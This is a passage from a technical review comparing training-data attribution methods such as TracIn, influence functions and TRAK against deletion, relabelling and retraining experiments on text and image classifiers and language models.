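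Averaging the scores over 20 models made TracInCP more stable. For the digits, the top-ranked tenth of training examples overlapped by 82% between two separate sets of 20 models, compared with 62% between two single models. With leave-one-out, the overlap rose only from 17% to 26% for the digits and stayed at about 10% for the letters, no better than chance.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out is a poor gold standard for neural networks, because the effect of an example depends on the state of the model and on the other examples. The concrete experiment suggests a milder conclusion, that removing a single example does have an average effect but 20 models are too few to measure it. The image tasks were also easy, with accuracies between 95% and 100%, so removing one image out of 800 or 1,000 probably made little difference.

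Stable scores can still be wrong. Karthikeyan and Søgaard also planted training images with a visual trigger and a false label, then checked which methods ranked them highly for test images with the same trigger. Averaged TracIn scores ranked the planted images highly in both the digit and letter datasets. Representer points, whose rankings had been very stable, did so only for the digits.

These results apply to images, but the practical lesson also holds for text. If an analyst ranks reviews with one model and retrains with new seeds, the ranking being tested depends partly on chance in the first run. *f-INE* adds that data with a low score in one run may be useful in the next.

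### Deletion tests on sentiment and inference

In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) ran the deletion test on SST-2 and MNLI. SST-2 is a two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with 6,920 training sentences. In MNLI, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used 10,000 MNLI training examples and adapted BERT to each task, reaching accuracies of 90.6% on SST-2 and 71.2% on MNLI.

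For each of 50 test texts, the 50 or 500 top-ranked training examples were deleted, the classifier was retrained, and the change in the probability of the originally predicted label was measured. The simplest methods ranked training texts by how similar their internal representations were to that of the test text, without using gradients or labels. The gradient methods used only the last layer. The gradient dot product in the table is TracIn computed at only the final checkpoint. The comparison did not include the full version, which uses several checkpoints.

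| Ranking method | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Similarity (Euclidean distance) | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Similarity (cosine) | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Similarity (dot product) | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
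| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |

With every method, removing the 500 top-ranked examples had a much larger effect than random removal. On SST-2, the average probability fell by about half, and Euclidean distance did slightly better than any gradient method. On MNLI, the gradient dot product produced the largest drop, 0.446.

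The results for removing 50 examples are less encouraging, and they matter more for explanation because people are unlikely to read a list of 500 texts. Gradient dot products were the best method for removing 500 examples but one of the worst for removing 50. On MNLI, removing the 50 examples with the highest gradient dot products lowered the probability by 0.022, less than random removal did. The random results had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so this ranking was indistinguishable from chance. All three similarity methods did better.

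The large drops on SST-2 may also be partly due to the labels of the deleted examples. The top 500 examples for a negative prediction are probably almost all negative, whereas 500 random sentences include both labels. Deleting 500 negative sentences, about 7% of the training set, makes negative sentences rarer as well as removing those that resemble the test text. A stricter control would delete 500 random sentences with the predicted label.

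Pezeshkpour and colleagues also compared each method's rankings from the trained classifier with its rankings from a classifier that had random parameters. If a method is faithful, the correlation between the two should be near zero. It was near zero for the similarity methods and the gradient cosine, but on SST-2 it was −0.29 for the gradient dot product and −0.30 for influence functions, which suggests that something other than training still shaped those rankings.

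Their last test did not involve retraining. It used HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs that expose a common artefact in inference models, the tendency to predict that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. A model with this artefact would predict that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Pezeshkpour and colleagues took HANS examples that their classifier got wrong in this way and measured the word overlap within the top-ranked training pairs, extending an analysis that Han and colleagues had done with influence functions. If the artefact came from training pairs with high overlap, a good ranking should place such pairs near the top.

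For the ten top-ranked pairs, the overlap was 0.40 with random selection, 0.44 with the gradient dot product and with influence functions, 0.56 with the gradient cosine and with cosine similarity, and 0.57 with Euclidean distance. Scaling seems to matter more than the choice between similarity and gradients, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues emphasise the success of similarity methods. Cosine did equally well on gradients and representations, and the dot product did no better on representations than on gradients.

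The similarity methods also depend on the model, because they compare representations from the trained classifier, which already reflect what it learned. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues used representations from a separate sentence encoder, the overlap fell to the level expected by chance. Similarity within the model is therefore a serious alternative to TracIn and takes little compute, but similarity in general is not necessarily a good guide to influence.

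### Predicting many retrained models at once

Deletion tests only examine the top of a ranking. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced a measure that uses all the scores, which they call the linear datamodeling score:

1. Draw 100 random halves of the training set.
2. Train five models on each half, and average their outputs for the test example. The output is the log-odds of the correct label, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
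3. Predict the output for each half by adding up the attribution scores of the training examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 actual averages.
5. Average this correlation over many test examples.

If τ(*z*) is the score of training example *z*, and f̄(*S*<sub>j</sub>) is the average output of the models trained on half *S*<sub>j</sub>, the score for one test example is

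$$\text{LDS}(z_{\text{test}}) = \operatorname{Spearman}\Big(\big\{\bar{f}(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{100},\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z \in S_j} \tau(z)\big\}_{j=1}^{100}\Big)$$

The rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. Suppose three different halves of the training set have summed scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and the models trained on them have average outputs of 2.9, 3.1 and 2.2. The scores rank the first half above the second, but the model trained on the second half has the higher average output, so the correlation is 0.5. It would be 1 if the two orders matched.

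Park and colleagues applied this measure to BERT classifiers trained on 50,000 examples from the question-answering task QNLI. TracIn scored 0.077 and influence functions 0.114, with 95% margins of about 0.03 and 0.04. Their own method, TRAK, scored 0.416. TRAK corrects for gradient directions that many training examples share and averages over models trained on different halves of the data. Datamodels, which fit attribution scores directly to the outputs of retrained models, scored 0.344 using 20,000 models.

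TracIn's 0.077 means that its summed scores barely predicted which half of the data would produce a more confident classifier. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since TRAK used ten trained models and TracIn only one. But the gap remained when both used 20 models on CIFAR-10 photographs, where TRAK scored 0.271 and TracIn 0.056. A cosine version of TracIn, which scales the gradients, generally performed about the same as the original.

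TRAK leads partly because Park and colleagues designed it to do well on this measure, although that doesn't explain why TracIn did so badly. The measure also adds up 25,000 scores for each half, so small errors in thousands of unimportant examples can outweigh a few correct scores at the top. A low value shows that TracIn poorly predicts the effect of large random changes to the data, but it doesn't show whether deleting the ten top-ranked examples would change a prediction.

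Park and colleagues also tested removal on a model that matches images with captions. For a given target pair, they removed the 400 top-ranked training pairs, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained ten times. The model's similarity score for the target pair fell by 0.36 when the removed pairs were chosen with TRAK, and by 0.11 when they were the nearest neighbours in the model's own representation. Removing the pairs chosen with TracIn had no significant effect. Choosing examples by nearest neighbours did much worse than the best attribution method here, unlike on SST-2.

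Texts that support an answer can also matter less than texts that merely look related. Park and colleagues trained a language model on short abstracts that state facts, using a benchmark from *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. Removing the abstracts that state the relevant facts reduced accuracy by 12%, while removing those that TRAK selected reduced it by 34%, averaged over eight models and 50 questions. Someone comparing the two sets by eye would probably have preferred the first. TRAK's selections may have mattered more because the model combined facts from several texts, or because it picked up a pattern such as the one linking the names of countries and nationalities.

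### Training on only the top-ranked examples

Gu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *IAEval*, reversed the deletion test by training a classifier on only the 100 top-ranked examples for a test text. They then checked whether it predicted the same label as a classifier trained on all the examples. They used RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, on two English and two Chinese datasets, and averaged the results over five seeds. They did not test TracIn, and the most similar of the three methods they compared was the cosine between last-layer gradients at the end of training.

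Pretrained networks can classify easy texts correctly after training on very few examples, so Gu and colleagues filtered out the easy test texts. They trained five models on 100 random examples each, discarded the test texts that at least four models classified correctly, and sampled 100 of the remaining texts.

| Examples used for training | SST-2 | MNLI | ChnSentiCorp (Chinese sentiment) | LCQMC (Chinese question matching) |
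|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most similar representations | 98.6% | 98.4% | 100% | 97.8% |
| 100 with the highest gradient cosine | 99.8% | 98.2% | 100% | 98.0% |
| 100 with the highest representer scores | 99.0% | 98.4% | 93.0% | 65.0% |
| 100 random | 28.0% | 32.6% | 55.8% | 47.4% |

The labels of the selected examples could explain the wide gap to random selection. A classifier trained on 100 negative reviews will call almost any review negative. If the top 100 examples nearly all carry the predicted label, agreement close to 100% shows only that the ranking selected examples with that label. The random scores are also low partly because the filter kept texts that classifiers trained on 100 random examples tend to get wrong, which is how random selection could reach only 28% on a task with two labels.

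Gu and colleagues also trained classifiers on examples from lower down the ranking. In their ideal result, agreement with the original classifier starts at 100% and drops to 0% once all the supporting examples are used up. The first two methods came fairly close on most datasets. But on a two-label task, a classifier that had learned nothing relevant should agree with the original about half the time. Agreement near 0% means that the classifier learned the opposite answer from the low-ranked examples, as it would if they carried the opposite label. Comparing the top 100 examples with 100 random examples of the same label would separate the effect of the texts from the effect of their labels.

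The comparison helps explain why representer points failed on LCQMC. For pairs of similar test texts, the method's lists of the top 1,000 training examples overlapped by 44%, compared with 1.2% for the other two methods. A small group of training examples with large loss gradients made up 98% of the top-ranked examples that Gu and colleagues examined. They checked the labels of 100 examples from this group and found 26% wrong, compared with 5% in a random sample of the training data. The tendency to favor examples with large gradients, which unscaled TracIn shares, made the selected examples worse for training.

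### The smallest set that would flip a prediction

In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change the predicted label, instead of fixing *k* in advance. They suggest people could use such a set to contest an automated decision. For instance, a student given a poor grade by an essay-scoring program could argue that the few training essays responsible had been graded wrongly.

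Trying every possible set of training examples is infeasible, so Yang and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how much removing each example would change the predicted probability. Their first algorithm sorts the examples by this estimate and adds up the changes until they would move the prediction across the decision threshold. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.61, and the largest estimated drops are 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. The first three add up to 0.12, which would lower the probability to 0.49, so the algorithm returns those three examples.

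The second algorithm tries to shrink the set. It estimates the parameters the classifier would have after the removal, uses them to recompute the influence of the examples in the set, and looks for a smaller subset that would be enough. It repeats this until it finds no improvement, which took 2.3 passes on average. For film reviews with word-count features, the average set shrank from 247 examples to 151.

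Yang and colleagues then removed the sets and retrained to check whether the predictions changed. All their classifiers were logistic regressions trained on either word counts or fixed text representations from BERT.

| Dataset | Features | Test texts for which the algorithm found a set | Test texts whose prediction flipped after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Word counts | 78% | 78% |
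| Film reviews | BERT | 79% | 72% |
| Essay grades | Word counts | 12% | 11% |
| Essay grades | BERT | 9% | 8% |
| Tweet sentiment | Word counts | 99% | 91% |
| Tweet sentiment | BERT | 90% | 68% |

When the algorithm returned a set of training examples, removing it usually flipped the prediction, although about a quarter of the sets failed with BERT features on tweets. In one case, the classifier wrongly labelled as negative a review that praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". Removing a single negative training review, which called another film a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", would have reversed the decision. The two reviews share little beyond a few words, so a person would have good grounds to object to the decision.

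The sets aren't guaranteed to be the smallest possible, and several different sets may flip the same prediction. For example, removing either of two different groups of ten training essays might raise the same essay's grade. In that case, removing the returned set is enough to change the grade, but that doesn't make the set the only reason for it.

The method's success also depends on the classifiers being simple. The loss of a regularised logistic regression has a single minimum, so retraining on the same data gives the same parameters whatever the seed, and any change in the prediction comes from the removed data. The features are also fixed, so removing reviews can only change the feature weights.

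Fine-tuning all of BERT removes both advantages. Removing training reviews can change how the model represents the test review, and a new seed can flip an uncertain prediction with no change to the data. A fair test on such a model would need to count how often predictions flip after random removals of the same size, and after retraining on the full data. Yang and colleagues leave more complex models to future work. A similar search can work on deep networks, at least for images. Park and colleagues used TRAK scores to find sets of training images whose removal makes a network misclassify a CIFAR-10 image, but they averaged the scores over 100 models.

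### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

If deleting top-ranked examples has little effect, the ranking may be wrong, or deletion may be a weak way to change what a model learns. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, separated these possibilities by making different changes to the same selected examples. They fine-tuned four open-weight language models, with one to seven billion parameters, on instruction-response pairs. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

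Luo and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how each training pair affected the probability of suitable abstentions on 300 separate questions. They selected the 2.5% of training pairs at each end of the ranking, which they call "helpful" and "harmful" to the behaviour. One "helpful" pair was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, followed by a refusal. One "harmful" pair was a question about whether two musical works were similar, followed by a confident answer.

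They then retrained the models after deleting the selected pairs, counting them twice, or rewriting their responses. When rewriting, they kept the instruction and replaced the response with either an abstention or text that encourages answering. They made the same changes to random pairs for comparison and kept the data order fixed across runs.

Deleting and upweighting examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and trying other weights did not make the pattern clearer. Rewriting had much larger effects in both directions, and rewriting the selected pairs usually had a larger effect than rewriting random pairs. The gains were concentrated on the kinds of question the ranking targeted, so the models were not simply abstaining from everything.

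Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different behaviour, refusing dangerous requests, on one seven-billion-parameter model. The table shows the scores after changes to the "helpful" pairs and to random pairs. Higher scores are better in every column. WildJailbreak and HarmBench contain harmful requests, while a low XSTest score means that a model refuses harmless ones.

| Change | Pairs changed | WildJailbreak, harmful requests | HarmBench | XSTest |
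|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | Helpful | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Deleted | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |
| Counted twice | Helpful | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Counted twice | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Helpful | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten to comply | Helpful | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
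| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Deleting the "helpful" pairs weakened refusals less than deleting random pairs on both tests of harmful requests, although it should have weakened them more. Rewriting these pairs as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score by 0.088, against 0.003 for random pairs, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Rewriting pairs so that the responses complied cut the WildJailbreak score by about the same amount whether the pairs were selected by ranking or at random, while on HarmBench the ranked pairs had twice the effect.

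For a classifier, the closest equivalent to rewriting a response is changing a label, which can have a much larger effect than deleting the example. TracIn's training-loss term is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the training example's own label. If *p* is 0.99 in a two-label classifier, deleting the example removes a term of 0.01, while switching its label replaces that term with one of 0.99 in the opposite direction, a change of 1.00. At those parameters, relabelling therefore has a hundred times the immediate effect of deletion. The same is true of a randomly chosen example with the same *p*, so a relabelling test needs its own random control.

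The results of Luo and colleagues suggest that a ranking may still be useful for changing a text classifier's behaviour when deleting the top-ranked examples has less effect than hoped, because correcting or rewriting those examples may work better than changing random ones. This remains to be tested on classifiers, since Luo and colleagues studied generated responses, ranked examples with influence functions instead of TracIn, and targeted a general behaviour instead of one prediction.

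Rewriting experiments are less informative about why a classifier made a particular decision. A rewritten example trains the model on something that was not in the original, so a large effect does not show that the original text caused the old behaviour. Deleting the original tests this more directly, despite the noise and redundancy.

Rewriting could still help explain a prediction if it changed only a suspected phrase and kept the label. An analyst could replace "these characters" in the 50 top-ranked reviews and retrain with several seeds. For comparison, the analyst could do the same with 50 random negative reviews that contain the phrase. If the probability of "negative" fell more after changing the top-ranked reviews, that would be evidence that the phrase matters in those particular reviews, which can't be shown by deleting them entirely.

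## Why scores and retraining disagree

Random seeds and redundant examples explain part of the gap between TracIn scores and retraining results. Some of the gap would remain without them because a TracIn score estimates how a training step changed the test loss at the time, whereas retraining measures how much of that change is left when training ends.

### What later steps do to a change

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, proposed finding influential examples by retracing the steps of the training run. Suppose each of *T* steps uses one example, and step *s* skips the review *z* while the other steps run as recorded. The skipped step would have subtracted δ = η<sub>s</sub>∇*L*(θ<sub>s</sub>, *z*) from the parameters, so immediately after it they differ from those of the original run by δ.

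At the next step, the gradient also differs from the original, by roughly *H*δ, where *H* is the Hessian of the loss at that step. The step subtracts the learning rate times this amount, which turns δ into (*I* − η*H*)δ. Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every later step applies a factor of the same kind. At the end, a dot product with the test gradient converts what remains of the difference into a change in the test loss:

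$$\eta_s \, \nabla L(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}})^{\top} \left[ \prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \right] \nabla L(\theta_s, z)$$

A positive result means that skipping the review would have raised the final test loss. TracIn's term for the same step is

$$\eta_s \, \nabla L(\theta_s, z_{\text{test}})^{\top} \, \nabla L(\theta_s, z)$$

TracIn drops all the factors for the later steps. It also takes the test gradient at step *s*, or at a nearby checkpoint, instead of at the end of training.

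A model with one parameter, θ, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the test example and all the training examples have the same loss, ½(θ − 1)², and training takes 21 steps from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The curvature is 1, so each later step multiplies a change in θ by 0.9, and only 12% of the change is left after 20 steps. The first step lowers the test loss by 0.095, close to TracIn's estimate of 0.1. But skipping that step raises the final test loss by only 0.0014, from 0.0060 to 0.0074, because the other 20 steps bring θ almost as close to 1. The formula with the factors predicts a rise of 0.0013, while the TracIn score is about 70 times too large as a prediction of the rise.

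Shrinkage can alter the ranking because some changes shrink by a much larger proportion than others. In a word-count classifier like the three-word example, the curvature for a word's weight grows with the number of training texts that contain the word. Suppose that one word occurs in half of the texts and another in one text in a thousand, that the learning rate is 0.1, and that the classifier's predicted probabilities stay near 50%. Ignoring interactions between words, a change to the common word's weight shrinks to about 8% of its size in 200 steps, while a change to the rare word's weight keeps more than 99%. The difference arises because training on other texts corrects the common word's weight far more often. TracIn gives a training review the same credit for sharing either word with the test review, so it probably overrates matches on common words.

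Changes can also grow in directions where the loss curves downwards, because the Hessian's entries there are negative and the factor exceeds 1. At a curvature of −5 and a learning rate of 0.01, a change becomes 2.65 times as large in 20 steps.

The same factors produce the inverse Hessian in influence functions. If training stays near its minimum for a long time and keeps using the same example, what remains of that example's past steps adds up. In one dimension with curvature *h*, the sum η(1 + (1 − η*h*) + (1 − η*h*)² + …) equals 1/*h*, which is the inverse Hessian. An influence function therefore includes the corrections by later steps, but only for a run that has settled at a minimum.

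Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, criticise TracIn for adding up the steps as if they were independent. The order of the steps doesn't affect the sum, but a change at one step alters every later step. They derived the missing term for an example whose weight changes throughout training, and tested it on BERT trained with plain gradient descent. Without this term, the predicted parameter changes were less accurate for every weight change they tried except the smallest, 0.0001.

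### The wrong optimiser and long training runs

Even with the factors for later steps, the formula is an approximation. Deng and colleagues measured how good it is by comparing its estimates with actual runs that left an example out of one step. They divide the error into three kinds:

- Configuration error arises when the formula doesn't match the actual training procedure, for example because it assumes a different optimiser.
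- Algorithm error comes from approximations, mainly from treating the effect of a change as linear.
- System error comes from rounding and from small irregularities in how graphics cards compute. It affects retraining too, and was small in their experiments.

The largest configuration error came from the optimiser. Most attribution formulas, including TracIn's, assume plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Parameters whose gradients are usually small therefore move about as far as the others.

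AdamW roughly divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size, which can reverse a ranking based on plain dot products. For example, a two-parameter model might have typical gradient sizes of 0.5 and 0.01 and a test gradient of (0.1, 0.05). Training review A has the gradient (0.1, 0) and review B has (0, 0.02). Their dot products with the test gradient are 0.010 and 0.001, so A ranks first. Dividing each training gradient by the typical sizes changes the scores to 0.02 for A and 0.10 for B, so B ranks first.

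Leaving out an example also changes the two running averages, which carry the change into later steps, so rescaling the gradients isn't enough for an exact correction. Deng and colleagues' method, AdamW-influence, tracks the parameters and both averages through the rest of training. It needs about three times the memory and computation of SGD-influence, the version for plain gradient descent. The table shows each method's rank correlation with the measured effects for models trained with AdamW.

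| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST digits | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Same network | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST digits | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
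| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Each correlation covers 200 left-out examples for the digit networks and 50 for the language models. Matching the influence method to the training optimiser raised the correlation in every case, and a reverse check supports this explanation. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, the correlation was 0.707 for SGD-influence and 0.047 for AdamW-influence.

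The learning rate matters as much as the optimiser. For the fully connected network, the correlation of AdamW-influence rose from 0.043 at a learning rate of 0.01 to 0.948 at 0.000001. The second figure is less impressive because the network had probably learned very little, and an example's effect is easy to predict when the model hardly changes. That run had only 78 steps, and AdamW moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so no parameter could move much further than 0.0001. The GPT-2 results are more encouraging because they use learning rates that are realistic for adapting a pretrained model.

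Errors also build up over the steps that follow the omission. For examples left out very near the end, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates that Deng and colleagues examined in detail. It was less accurate over longer runs. With GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the number of training passages from 512 to 1,024, which also doubled the run from 48 steps to 96, cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the same change reduced it only slightly, from 0.810 to 0.785.

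Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each training example without retraining. On the digit networks, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error in the predicted parameters. An analyst could use the estimates to decide which scores to distrust, but the formula applies to AdamW-influence and would need a new derivation for TracIn.

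The table has no correlations for TracIn. Unlike TracIn, SGD-influence keeps the factors for later steps and uses the final test gradient, so its correlations can't be used as estimates of TracIn's. The problem with the optimiser still applies to TracIn. The number of remaining steps should matter at least as much for it, because it ignores what those steps do. Any method that treats the effect of a step as linear is also less accurate when the learning rate is high.

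The target was also easier to predict than the result of full retraining, which removes every use of an example and usually changes the random seed. Someone who deletes a review and trains a new classifier should expect lower correlations than these.

Deng and colleagues included TracIn when they used scores to choose training data for Llama 3.2-1B. They chose from Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and responses, and tested the model on a set of questions called TyDi QA. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When they trained all parameters on half of the data, choosing by TracIn gave a perplexity of 2.15, compared with 1.96 for AdamW-influence, both computed after a complete training run. TracIn came last in all eight comparisons. TracIn differs from AdamW-influence both in the optimiser it assumes and in ignoring later training steps, so the result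 doesn't show which difference made it perform worse.

Choosing data during training by its estimated effect only a few steps ahead lowered perplexity further, to 1.89. On the digits, the best distance to look ahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error.

### Predictions that hold for only a few steps

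Schioppa and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about long runs, and theirs covers TracIn directly. They asked how far apart two training runs drift if one of them gives an example a slightly different weight. For plain gradient descent they proved the bound

$$\lVert \theta_{\varepsilon,T} - \theta_{0,T} \rVert \;\le\; C\,\varepsilon\, S \left(1 + e^{2AS}\right)$$

Here ε is the change in weight and *S* is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. *C* bounds how much the new weight changes the gradients, and *A* bounds how sharply the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. Because of the exponential, even a very small ε can lead to a large gap if training goes on long enough. A linear estimate is then unreliable, even if it includes the factors for later steps.

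A bound only limits how large the gap can become, so Schioppa and colleagues also measured the gap itself. They took a partly trained BERT sentiment classifier, gave 16 training sentences from SST-2 extra weight, and continued training. The gap did grow exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, quickly at first and then more slowly. They found the same pattern in an image classifier.

They then tested whether scores could predict the resulting changes in loss. Starting from a fixed BERT checkpoint, they slightly reduced the weight of one training sentence and continued training, repeating this for 32 sentences. After each step, they compared the losses on 16 test sentences with those from ordinary training, and correlated the differences with the TracIn scores from the starting checkpoint. They ran the experiment 25 times with different sentences.

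The correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. Random seeds can't explain this, because the runs used the same batches in the same order and the same random choices within the network. Computing TracIn from three checkpoints instead of one didn't help, and the peak was slightly lower. The correlation fell more slowly when BERT was trained with plain gradient descent. The correlation for an influence function declined in the same way as TracIn's.

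This is a loss of predictive accuracy, although Schioppa and colleagues call it the fading of influence. The effect of a skipped step did shrink in the one-parameter example, but in the BERT experiment the two runs kept moving apart, so the reduced weight may have had a growing effect that the starting scores could not predict.

Schioppa and colleagues found that a version of TracIn with gradients rescaled to allow for Adam, a close relative of AdamW, predicted the changes less well than the ordinary version. This seems to conflict with the findings of Deng and colleagues. The likely explanation is that rescaling corrects only part of the mismatch. Unlike AdamW-influence, it doesn't follow the running averages through the later steps.

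### Correcting a prediction with a few training steps

Scores that are accurate for only a few training steps may still be useful for changing a prediction within those steps. Schioppa and colleagues tested this on sentences that the BERT classifier got wrong. In one version, they took the 50 strongest proponents of the wrong prediction, relabelled them with the test sentence's correct label, and trained on them for at most 50 steps. In the other, they trained on the 50 strongest opponents with their labels unchanged. As a control, they relabelled random training sentences that carried the wrongly predicted label.

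Both versions corrected far more errors than the control. On CIFAR-10 photographs, relabelled proponents raised the success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Opponents did not work on CIFAR-10 because, with ten classes, only 54% of them had the label needed for the test photograph.

Most labels in SST-2 are right, so relabelling a proponent usually means training the model on a wrong label. A more natural use of relabelling is to correct labels that are already wrong. Schioppa and colleagues looked for such cases in a set of Wikipedia comments with many labelling errors, and found 14 misclassified comments that each had a mislabelled training comment among their strong proponents. In one case, the classifier had misclassified a harmless apology beginning "Stupid me" as toxic. The mislabelled proponent was the equally harmless "By the way, sorry about that stupid edit."

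When Schioppa and colleagues trained on the corrected proponent, the prediction changed after 3.0 steps on average, and 98.1% of predictions on other comments stayed the same. When they swapped the proponents among the test comments, the change took 5.1 steps on average, and 96.3% stayed the same. The advantage is modest and the sample is small. They also chose pairs in which the proponent was both high-scoring and mislabelled, so the results don't show how often an analyst would find such a proponent.

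All the correction experiments ranked training examples using an influence function restricted to the directions of strongest curvature, so it is unknown whether TracIn would do as well. As with the rewriting experiments, a successful correction doesn't show that the original example caused the error, but it may be enough for someone who only wants to fix the prediction.

### What influence functions estimate in deep networks

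Researchers had already debated a similar mismatch for influence functions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with retraining results on networks of increasing size. For a tiny network that classified iris flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. On MNIST digits, with weight decay and the test image with the highest loss, the correlation fell from 0.87 for a small network to 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet it was below 0.15. The retraining results were also noisy at that scale, and Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of images instead of single ones.

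Their retraining began from the trained parameters rather than from scratch. They reported similar correlations for the two procedures, but later work suggests that this doesn't hold generally. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) removed 20 digits one at a time from the training set of a small fully connected network. The rank correlation between influence estimates and actual changes in test loss was 0.01 when they retrained from scratch and 0.35 when they retrained from the trained parameters.

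Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch to five sources. Three accounted for most of it:

- The estimates describe changes near the trained parameters, while training from scratch can end up somewhere else entirely.
- The constant that makes the Hessian invertible also acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so further training changes them even if no example is missing.

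The linear approximation and the imprecise calculation of the inverse Hessian contributed much less to the disagreement. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a new target, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained network and raises the loss on the removed example, while penalising changes to the parameters and to the predictions on the training data. For the fully connected network, the influence estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with this target. For ResNet-20, a deeper network, the correlation was 0.76 with this target and −0.06 with retraining from scratch.

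Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of removing a training document and retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for language models. This interpretation gives people developing better estimators a definite quantity to estimate. It also confirms that the score doesn't show whether the classifier would still call the review negative if a training document had never existed.

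### Sensitivity to further training

Many people who want to explain a classifier have only the training data and the finished model, downloaded from a public site. They can't use earlier checkpoints, and they may not know how the developer trained the model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that in this situation one should measure how sensitive the final model is to a training example, rather than how much the example contributed.

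A model's sensitivity to a training example can be measured by continuing training from the final parameters twice, once on all the data and once without that example. The sensitivity is the difference in test loss between the two runs, averaged over many seeds. The run on all the data is needed for comparison because most models would change anyway if training continued.

Gradient scores can be derived as approximations of this target. If further training is so short that the curvature of the loss is negligible, the predicted sensitivity is proportional to the dot product of the training and test gradients at the final parameters, which is TracIn with only the last checkpoint. Including the curvature gives the influence function. The derivation doesn't require a convex loss or a model that has reached its minimum. It also doesn't justify scaling the gradients to length one, and the unscaled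 dot product generally did better in the experiments.

Wei and colleagues compared eight gradient methods with further training on four tabular datasets, on CIFAR-10 photographs and on SST-2. On the tabular data, the dot product often matched the measured sensitivities well at first, but less well as further training went on. Influence functions were steadier but never matched as well as the dot product at its best. This agrees with what Schioppa and colleagues found for continued training. On two of the tabular datasets, Wei and colleagues also compared the scores with leave-one-out retraining from scratch and found almost no correlation.

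Wei and colleagues found that gradient scores were much less similar to measured sensitivities on text than on the tabular data. They adapted BERT to SST-2, reaching 92.9% accuracy, and measured its sensitivity to 50 training sentences on 100 test sentences. They used 100 seeds for each training sentence, at about 12 minutes a run, which took about 1,000 GPU hours in total. Averaging over more seeds increased the similarity, and 10 or 20 seeds provided most of the gain.

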